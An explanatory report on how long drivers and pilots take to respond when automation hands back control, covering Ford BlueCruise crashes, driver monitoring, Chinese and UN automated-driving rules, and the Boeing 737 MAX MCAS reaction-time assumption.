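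The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March, at 3:16 a.m. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. It hit a car whose driver had apparently stopped to help another motorist, and killed both men. The curve of the road allowed a clear view of the stopped car for about 5 s at the Ford's speed, or almost 8 s at the speed limit. Another car, travelling ahead of the Ford, may have blocked part of that view before it swerved out of the way. The NTSB could not tell when it swerved, because the BlueCruise computer saved only the last 2 s before impact.

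The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. A photograph taken by the car's camera 2 s before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

### Why the Fords did not brake

In the Philadelphia crash, the stopped car first appeared in the combined radar and camera data 0.4 s before impact. The software rated its confidence in that detection at 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The collision warning required less confidence, but the software requested it only in the last 0.2 s, and it may never have reached the driver.

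Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, could not have helped either. Ford programmed it so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it ignored any stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up bridges and road signs, which the software can mistake for stopped cars. Ford wanted to avoid braking for false alarms, which is also why Uber added its one-second pause.

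Hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph drivers could take both hands off the wheel while the cruise control did not respond to stopped cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention this limit. It also said that emergency braking worked up to the car's top speed, with reduced performance in some conditions. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night.

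The Mach-E did well in emergency-braking tests, but those tests did not cover these conditions. When Ford built these two cars, the American tests with a stopped vehicle went no faster than 25 mph and the European ones no faster than 50 mph.

A new US standard goes further by requiring most new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to about 90 mph they must at least brake, although the standard does not set a minimum speed reduction. The NTSB calculates that a car that brakes just early enough to stop from 62 mph would slow from 74 to 39 mph before impact. In one study of rear-end crashes, that reduction in speed lowered the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

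### The duty to watch

Carmakers respond that a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, and Ford's manual tells drivers so. After the NTSB presented its findings, Ford pointed out that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. By SAE's definition, a Level 2 system can recognise only some hazards, so it can miss a stopped car without malfunctioning. The driver was also never promised any notice before the system switches off.

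Much of the evidence supports the carmakers' factual claims. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both Ford BlueCruise crashes. One driver was reading a map and the other was drunk. The hazard was visible for at least 5 s in more than half of the Tesla crashes for which NHTSA could measure this.

But drivers who are told to watch do not always do so. The NTSB cites decades of research across several industries that found people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. On real roads, drivers using Level 2 systems look away for longer and use their phones more than when they drive themselves. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, owners of three makes of car believed that doing other things was safer with the system on. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating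 their car as fully self-driving.

Drivers who only glance at the road now and then can react too late to avoid a crash. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 s before a collision, just as the driver looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 s at a display in the car, drivers responded in 1.5 s on average and nobody crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 s, they took 2 s and crashed more often. The participants were driving manually, so drivers who expect the car to handle hazards might be slower still.

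The driver-monitoring systems in these crashes required little attention to the road. Ford's camera system warned drivers after they had looked away for 5 s, but a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 s and 8 s before impact, and the software classed him as attentive in the last 5 s. In Philadelphia, it classed the driver as looking at the road. When investigators repeated her posture in another Mach-E, the system consistently misclassified looking at a phone on top of the wheel as looking through the windscreen.

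Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe, has stricter criteria. For full marks, a car must warn the driver after 3 s of looking away. It must also warn once glances away add up to 10 s within any 30 s, and only a 2 s look at the road resets that count. In the San Antonio crash, each warning would have come at least 2 s earlier under the 3 s limit. The driver would have reached the 10 s total about 8 s before impact, and his brief looks at the road after that would not have reset it. But he had already ignored or forgotten two warnings, so an earlier one might not have saved the Honda's driver.

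Better monitoring also does not prove that Level 2 driving is safer overall. An IIHS study of older Nissan and BMW models found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only collision warnings, emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features.

The carmakers' argument may decide who is legally responsible, but it does not give a driver who has stopped watching any more time to react. NHTSA similarly holds that misuse by the driver does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design made it foreseeable. The NTSB has asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight, and to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is active. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise and stepped up that investigation in January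 2025.

### China's new requirements

Chinese regulators have approved a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026. Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) announced it in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about three months after the report of the Anshun crash. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined steering and speed assistance, and more than 30% have a navigation-assisted version like the one in the Xiaomi.

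The standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems. Manufacturers will have to pass track tests, road tests and a review of their documents. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) adds that the standard has rules on data recording, user instructions and driver training. According to Finet's summary, the September 2025 draft included 46 track tests and 72 hours of road testing, and required cars to monitor the driver and, in some circumstances, disable the system.

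Data recording may do the most to settle the argument about blame, if the records show when a system released control and what it had detected by then. But the standard may not lengthen warnings, since Gasgoo's outline of it mentions no minimum time between an alert and the system switching off.

A separate standard will make emergency braking compulsory for light vehicles. It replaces a voluntary one and takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*.

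## The ten-second rule for automated cars

Conditional automation lets the driver look away, so its rules have to guarantee notice before the driver must take over, which driver assistance does not. The main international rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than 10 s after the request.

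Ten seconds of notice is useful only if the car can drive safely for that long. A car that just meets the regulation's minimum sensor range may first detect a stationary obstacle about 4 s before impact. For sudden hazards, the regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

### From takeover request to standstill

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures.

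How early the request comes depends on the reason for it. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies if part of the system fails.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
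|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stop any entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the warning more urgent and include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start the minimum risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s | Reach a standstill, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

The car may slow down during the first 10 s, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example if something is blocking the road. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder very briefly to get the driver's attention. After the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the car.

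At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 s and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². If it holds its speed while it waits for the driver, it must issue the request at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 m is enough.

Severe failures are an exception, so drivers have the weakest guarantee of notice when the car is least able to drive safely on its own. If the car loses its power supply or a tyre suddenly deflates, for example, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its other requirements in such cases, and requires only that it aim for a safe handover.

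In urgent takeovers, almost all drivers touch the controls in less than ten seconds. On the lognormal curve used earlier, 99% do so within 6.7 s. Most of those who let the full ten seconds pass would probably be asleep, ill or unaware that the request was meant for them.

### Checking that the driver can respond

The car must also check that someone is able to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two such signs in the last 30 s, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 s, it must issue a takeover request.

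Under these limits, if a driver loses consciousness just after the car has registered two signs of availability, the car could wait 30 s before the warning, another 15 s before the request and another 10 s before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 km in those 55 s. A system that tracks closed eyes would probably react much sooner, and the regulation lets a car treat the driver as unavailable at any time. The car is also still driving itself, so the delay matters only if something happens that it cannot handle alone.

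The checks show that the driver is awake and in the right seat, but a person absorbed in a film could also pass them by blinking and moving their head. The rule on entertainment applies only to the car's own screens, so a driver may still be holding a phone when the takeover request comes. Holding a phone tends to delay the takeover by more than a second.

### When the system may let go

Regulation 157 is meant to stop drivers from taking over without looking at the road, as some did on the test track. If a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It can check whether the driver is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

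However, a driver who is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the system also switches it off, and in that case the regulation does not require the car to check where the driver is looking. This exception makes sense if the driver has seen a hazard that the car has missed, but it also lets a startled driver take control before understanding the situation.

Several other provisions address failures like those in the driver-assistance crashes:

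- In an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger of a collision has passed. Autopilot typically let go in the last second.
- When the system switches off, it may not leave another system in continuous control of speed or steering. Autopilot left cruise control on when drivers accidentally switched off its steering.
- Emergency braking must stay available after the system switches off.

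The car must also record every takeover request, emergency manoeuvre and deactivation, with the reason for each. The times need only be accurate to within 1 s, which is too coarse for the last moments before a crash, but the record must show the order of events. The order would usually be enough to establish whether the system disengaged before the driver took over.

### Ten seconds and 150 metres

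The minimum sensor range increases with the system's top speed. The regulation bases it on braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but well short of what most cars can do on a dry road. The table compares this range with the distance a car covers in 10 s:

| Top speed | Minimum sensor range | Time to impact at that range | Time left before braking at 5 m/s² must begin | Distance covered in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
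| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 1.1 s | 167 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.7 s | 0.5 s | 222 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 3.6 s | 0.5 s | 306 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 0.5 s | 361 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that first detects a stopped lorry 150 m ahead would, without braking, hit it almost 6 s before the ten seconds ran out. If the car left the braking to an average driver, who takes 2.7 s to respond, the driver would have about 52 m left to brake. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance, the car would still hit the lorry at roughly 86 km/h.

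The half-second in the fourth column is enough for a machine, which needs time to build up braking force but not to return its attention to the road. The sensor range must be the distance at which the system, even after years of wear, can reliably recognise an object and send a command to the brakes, so it should already account for most of the processing delay.

Longer-range sensors would help, but they would have to recognise the lorry at about 450 m to give a driver 10 s to respond and still leave room to brake at 7 m/s² from 130 km/h. That is well beyond the 300 m that 黄 reports for the best lidar.

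The figures also depend on the road surface. If a car can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet or icy, a sensor range of 150 m lets it stop in time only at speeds up to about 102 km/h. The regulation requires the car to lower its maximum speed in such conditions so that it can always stop behind a stationary vehicle. This requirement did not apply to Ford's BlueCruise because it is a Level 2 system.

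### Emergency manoeuvres

Under the regulation, a collision risk is "imminent" if braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision. For a car travelling at 130 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent 130 m from the obstacle, which the car reaches 20 m after the obstacle enters the minimum sensor range. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, and it may swerve. It may cross into another lane only if it can sense what is beside and behind it and swerving is at least as safe as braking.

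Uber's software paused for one second at a similar threshold, whereas Regulation 157 requires the car to act. Under the regulation, the car should also slow down earlier for hazards it can already detect, so that most never become emergencies.

The clearest example is the rule for vehicles that cut in. If a slower vehicle moves into the lane at a steady speed, the car must avoid hitting it whenever

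time to impact > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to impact is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by then.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 120 km/h and a lorry cuts in at 80 km/h. The closing speed is 11.1 m/s, so the limit is 11.1/12 + 0.35 = 1.28 s, which corresponds to a gap of 14 m. If the gap is any longer, the car must avoid the collision.

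The first term is the latest useful action time for braking at 6 m/s². The 0.35 s is the time the machine has to react and build up braking force. If an average driver with a takeover time of 2.7 s had to brake instead, the gap would need to be about 40 m.

When the gap is too short, the regulation no longer requires the car to avoid the crash, but the system still must not switch off. In the crash near Anshun, the driver reported that the assistance system quit 10 m behind a lorry. If the lorry had just cut in at 80 km/h, a system approved under Regulation 157 would not have been required to avoid the crash, but it would have had to keep braking.

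The rule for pedestrians is narrower. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only needs strategies for reducing the risk. The Tempe crash would have been outside these limits, since the car was travelling at about 70 km/h.

### The attentive driver in Annex 3

For situations without a specific rule, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers two models of such a driver as guidance. The driver in the first model can only brake, and responds to a vehicle cutting in as follows:

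1. The other vehicle drifts more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which is as far as vehicles normally wander.
2. The driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 s to start braking.
4. The braking takes 0.6 s to reach its full force of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

Braking therefore starts after 1.15 s. In the lorry example, this driver could avoid the collision if the time to impact was at least 2.2 s, or a gap of 24 m, when the lorry first drifted too far. The 24 m is not directly comparable with the 14 m in the cut-in formula, because the formula uses the gap at a later moment, when the lorry is already over the line.

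The 1.15 s is a benchmark for the machine, based on a model driver who watches the road throughout. Using it to estimate how fast a driver watching a film could take over would be a serious mistake, because takeovers in experiments took more than twice as long on average.

A human benchmark could also be too lenient, because a machine can react faster than a person. If engineers classed every crash the model driver could not prevent as unpreventable, a car might be approved without making full use of its faster reactions. According to the annex, the car may be able to prevent some of these crashes, and the regulation separately requires it to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

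### Stopping in a live lane

The minimum risk manoeuvre can create a new danger by leaving a stationary car on a motorway. The regulation requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most, such as the hard shoulder or an emergency bay, but if the car cannot reach one, it may stop in its own lane.

Systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Systems limited to 60 km/h or less don't have to, so they can legally stop in the middle lane. That may be reasonable in a traffic jam, but it becomes more dangerous if the jam clears while the car is stopped there.

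Changing lanes with an unresponsive driver also has risks. The car should normally wait 3 s after the start of the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. If it braked at 4 m/s² during that time, it would slow from 130 to 87 km/h, making it harder to merge with faster traffic. It may brake more gently, but it must also check for vehicles approaching from behind. The regulation allows the car to make those vehicles brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² in an ordinary lane change, presumably because reaching the hard shoulder is worth some disruption.

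The San Antonio crash shows how dangerous a car stopped in a live lane can be. Hazard lights might have helped, but Teslas have hit emergency vehicles, which are usually much easier to notice than a car with its hazard lights on. A following car with automation like Ford's might slow for a vehicle it had detected before that vehicle stopped, but ignore the same vehicle if it arrived a minute later and found it already stationary.

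The danger also grows the longer the car stands there. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 83 will reach the stopped car in five minutes. Each must stop or change lanes, and some of the drivers will be looking at a phone.

Still, a safe handover is seldom possible by the time the car starts to stop itself, because the driver has ignored at least ten seconds of warnings. How soon the car has to stop depends on what has gone wrong. If the driver has fallen asleep but the car is working normally, it can often continue to a safer place. The regulation allows this, because ten seconds is the minimum wait and 4 m/s² is the normal maximum for braking. A car that slows from 130 km/h at 1 m/s² has 36 s and about 650 m in which to find a gap and reach the hard shoulder. A car with failing brakes or sensors may not be able to do this, and stopping in the lane may then be the least bad choice.

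### Cars sold under the rule

Carmakers have applied Regulation 157 cautiously. Germany approved the first system under it, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. Drive Pilot initially worked at up to 60 km/h, and Germany later allowed 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h. Both were expensive options on large saloons. According to press reports in January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, at least for now.

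A slower car travels less far during a ten-second takeover, but still much farther than the minimum sensor range. At 95 km/h, it covers 264 m in 10 s, while the regulation requires a sensor range of about 83 m, which the car covers in 3.1 s. These cars therefore rely on their own emergency braking for a sudden obstacle, as a 130 km/h system would.

### Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. It covers conditional automation and higher levels, including cars without a driver. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

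The forum wrote a parallel text for countries that do not use UN approvals, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes that text as a non-binding template that each country can choose to make law. China also has its own mandatory standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Chinese standard requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over.

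Regulation 185 divides automated driving features into two kinds. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that one kind needs a "fallback user" who takes over on request, and the other is designed to work without one. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

The car must also check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. According to the online glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, the user must be correctly seated, able to drive, in contact with the steering control and looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divides the driver's view into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the side windows. Under this guidance, one glance at one zone may be enough in some situations but not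 others.

### What replaced the fixed limits

Regulation 185 appears to have no equivalent of the ten-second rule. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley of a draft of the parallel text, found that the draft had no objective and quantitative performance requirements. Proposals to amend the two texts also refer to "the time available" for the handover without giving a number of seconds.

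Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. They must also have an audited system for managing safety and monitor their cars after sale. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

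Under a safety case, a manufacturer could justify a time budget that varies with the driver and the situation, as Liang and colleagues propose. That flexibility is useful because ten seconds is too long for a hazard 150 m away and may be needlessly short for a motorway exit that has been on the map since the journey began.

An approval authority can check a ten-second limit with a stopwatch. A manufacturer's claim that drivers will have enough time is much harder to judge, because the judgment depends on who was tested and how many. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drivers would fail to take over, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 drivers with no failures. Most of the experiments described earlier had fewer than 60 participants.

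The draft guidance does little to settle this. One proposal from the European Commission encourages manufacturers to test people other than engineers and to explain how they chose the number of participants. Another proposal removes references to participant numbers and sample-size calculations from the guidance on testing the car's fallback response. The forum may adopt the finished guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation could take effect about two months earlier.

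The mitigated risk condition also needs a clearer definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to clarify that cars must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they are designed for, whether or not they have a fallback user. In October, Britain still listed how to define the condition and how to assess its risks among the open questions.

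That month, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Several resemble requirements already in Regulation 157. The car would have to make its warnings more urgent if the driver was not responding, and suspend its own entertainment when the handover began. It would also have to stop the handover and move to a mitigated risk condition if the driver was not ready when time ran out.

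Other proposals go further than Regulation 157. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could take back full control if the driver was not driving safely. That could help drivers whose steering is still unsettled after a takeover, like those in the Leeds simulator. The driver would also have to show an appropriate response before the handover was complete, so sitting in the right position and looking ahead would not be enough.

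One amendment deals with a negative time margin. If there was too little time for a handover, the car would have to skip it and go straight to a mitigated risk condition. Engineers would still have to decide how much time is too little, and for which drivers.

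## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot reaction

Aircraft designers have long assumed that people respond to a fault within a certain number of seconds. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would recognise a flight-control fault in about one second and respond about three seconds later. Such a fault contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. On both flights, the pilots first used the trim switches to correct the fault 11 or 12 seconds after it began.

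### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down balance. Pilots call this adjustment trim.

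MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was above a threshold. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight. A single sensor that wrongly read high could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight.

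The original version worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near the stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. The history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The stabiliser moved at 0.27° per second. If the original version moved at the same rate, the redesign made a slow response much more costly:

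| | Original limit | Limit from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach it | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 4 s | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 10 s | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS started again 5 s after they released the switches. On the Lion Air recording, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at only about 0.2° per second, so undoing a full activation took about 12 s. After a one-second correction of about 0.2°, MCAS could move the stabiliser up to 2.5° in the opposite direction.

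To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to set two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor. They could then trim only by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing had already built a more limited MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Few airline pilots knew the MAX had MCAS. Within hours of approving the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA later agreed.

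### Where the four seconds came from

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from several countries' aviation authorities, traces the assumed pilot reaction time to FAA guidance for test flights. Under that guidance, test pilots trying out a fault wait before recovering, often one second to recognize the fault and three to react, so that the test allows for a pilot's delay. The three seconds date back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The team cites autopilot guidance from 1968 as an example.

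Manufacturers seem to have turned this waiting time into a design assumption. In four seconds, MCAS would move the stabiliser by a little over 1°, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The guidance required a manufacturer to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second, so manufacturers had little reason to check whether pilots needed longer.

The review team found no studies that supported the guidance, and several that contradicted it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumes to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. An airline pilot on an ordinary flight also expects no fault, unlike a test pilot, who knows which one is coming and how to correct it.

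Official accounts of the assumption differ. The House committee describes the guidance as presuming that pilots complete the procedure within four seconds, but the passage that the Joint Authorities Technical Review quotes specifies when test pilots should begin recovering. This matters because the runaway stabiliser procedure has several steps, including disengaging the autopilot and setting the cutout switches. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives no number of seconds. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, a phrase also used in FAA guidance.

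### How the assumption lowered the hazard rating

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major fault may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The rating depended on pilots noticing the fault quickly and either trimming against it or following the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

The rating also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation analysis site AirInsight, found that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to trace the effects of each component failure or work back from the hazard to its possible causes. Only the two higher ratings require those analyses. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly therefore allowed it to skip the work most likely to reveal what could delay them.

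Boeing tested pilots in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the control column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a sensor sets off.

According to AirlineRatings' summary of the Indonesian findings, Boeing also never simulated the full 2.5° movement at low speed or repeated activations. The NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 redesign and left the rating unchanged. Both accounts can be true if the reassessment left out the full movement.

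For manoeuvres outside the normal range, Boeing used the higher "hazardous" rating, which requires a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of an MCAS failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would have been low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a non-standard use of the 1-in-1,000 figure, which comes from guidance for choosing flight tests.

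In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's trimming, another engineer wrote that this was probably not a safety issue, except that the aircraft could end up badly out of trim over time if the pilot fought MCAS. After a review that month, Boeing decided against a redesign. It later told the FAA that it had judged repeated activations no worse than one.

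### The ten-second simulator finding

By November 2012, Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to react. In a simulator test, the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used in flight tests. One pilot, with good teamwork in the cockpit, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic, because the aircraft had gained too much speed to recover.

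The engineer who reported this asked whether Boeing should rate the fault as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating, relying on training and teamwork. It repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview in 2020.

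In this test, a response after about four seconds was soon enough and one after more than ten was too late. The latest effective response time lay somewhere between the two, so ten seconds is not a measured deadline. The test also took place before Boeing increased MCAS's power, and in a manoeuvre that neither accident flight was performing.

Still, the finding was a good reason to doubt Boeing's assumption. One of the two test pilots took more than twice as long to react as Boeing had assumed. If Boeing had planned for the slowest crew, as the nuclear guidelines recommend, it would have had to assume a reaction time of more than ten seconds.

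### Lion Air 610

A different crew encountered the fault on the same aircraft the night before the crash. Engineers had just fitted a replacement sensor on the left side, and it read about 21° higher than the one on the right. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off electric trim. He later turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off again for the rest of the flight.

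The crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times the assumed four seconds, according to ThePrint's report on the Indonesian findings. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stall warning or his use of the cutout switches.

The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with the same sensor. The times in the table come from the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT. On the recorder's scale, one trim unit is about one degree of stabiliser movement, and lower values mean more nose-down trim. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

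| Time before the recording ends | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 min 19 s | Left stick shaker starts | Taking off |
| 11 min 10 s | Airspeed readings disagree | First officer tells the captain |
| 10 min 42 s | Altitude readings disagree | First officer tells the captain |
| 10 min 17 s | | Captain asks for the unreliable-airspeed steps; no response |
| 9 min 21 s | Flaps fully up; automatic trim pushes the nose down for 10 s | Captain asks for flaps after 8 s, and nose-up trim begins after 11 s |
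| 6 min 37 s | | First officer starts reading the unreliable-airspeed checklist |
| 6 min 27 s to 1 min 12 s | Flaps up again; MCAS activates 21 times | Crew trims against it each time |
| 1 min 6 s | | Captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 54 s | Automatic trim for 8 s, to 3.4 units | Nose-up trim for 1 s |
| 27 s | MCAS for 8 s, to 1.3 units | Pulls with a force of 82 lb (37 kg), then trims for 2 s |
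| 11 s | MCAS for 4 s, to 0.3 units | Pulls with 93 lb (42 kg), then trims for 2 s |
| 8 s | Descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute | |

The crew's first correction with the trim switches was slow, but later ones were faster. In the 21 activations before the captain handed over control, the median time from the start of MCAS to the crew's nose-up trim was about four seconds. This was about as fast as Boeing had assumed, but it did not stop the fault from returning.

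The crew could not get ahead of MCAS because it kept reactivating soon after they corrected the trim. In four seconds, MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 1.1°, which took the crew five or six seconds to undo. MCAS then paused for five seconds and started again. These times add up to a cycle of roughly 15 s, and the recorded activations came about 16 s apart. For more than five minutes, the crew had only about five seconds at a time when neither they nor MCAS was moving the trim.

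The captain kept the aircraft roughly in balance. After the handover, the first officer trimmed nose-up in short bursts totalling about 10 s, while the automatic system trimmed nose-down for about 23 s. KNKT's timeline does not record the captain telling him how much trimming had been needed.

### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. According to the NTSB, which drew on Ethiopia's preliminary report, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 9 s once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The captain began trimming nose-up about 3 s after MCAS stopped, but undid only part of the movement. MCAS started again 5 s after he stopped trimming.

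The captain fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them, as the runaway-stabiliser procedure required. This stopped MCAS but left the crew with only the hand-turned wheel to trim the aircraft. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, they found that manual trim was not working.

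High speed was a likely reason the trim wheel was so hard to turn. The air load on the tail rises with the square of speed, so an increase from 250 to 340 knots raises it by 85%. Ethiopia's preliminary report shows that the engines stayed near take-off thrust and that the speed passed the aircraft's 340-knot limit. The crew were also pulling back on the column to keep the nose up, which put more load on the stabiliser and made the wheel even harder to turn. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped while the aircraft was close to the ground.

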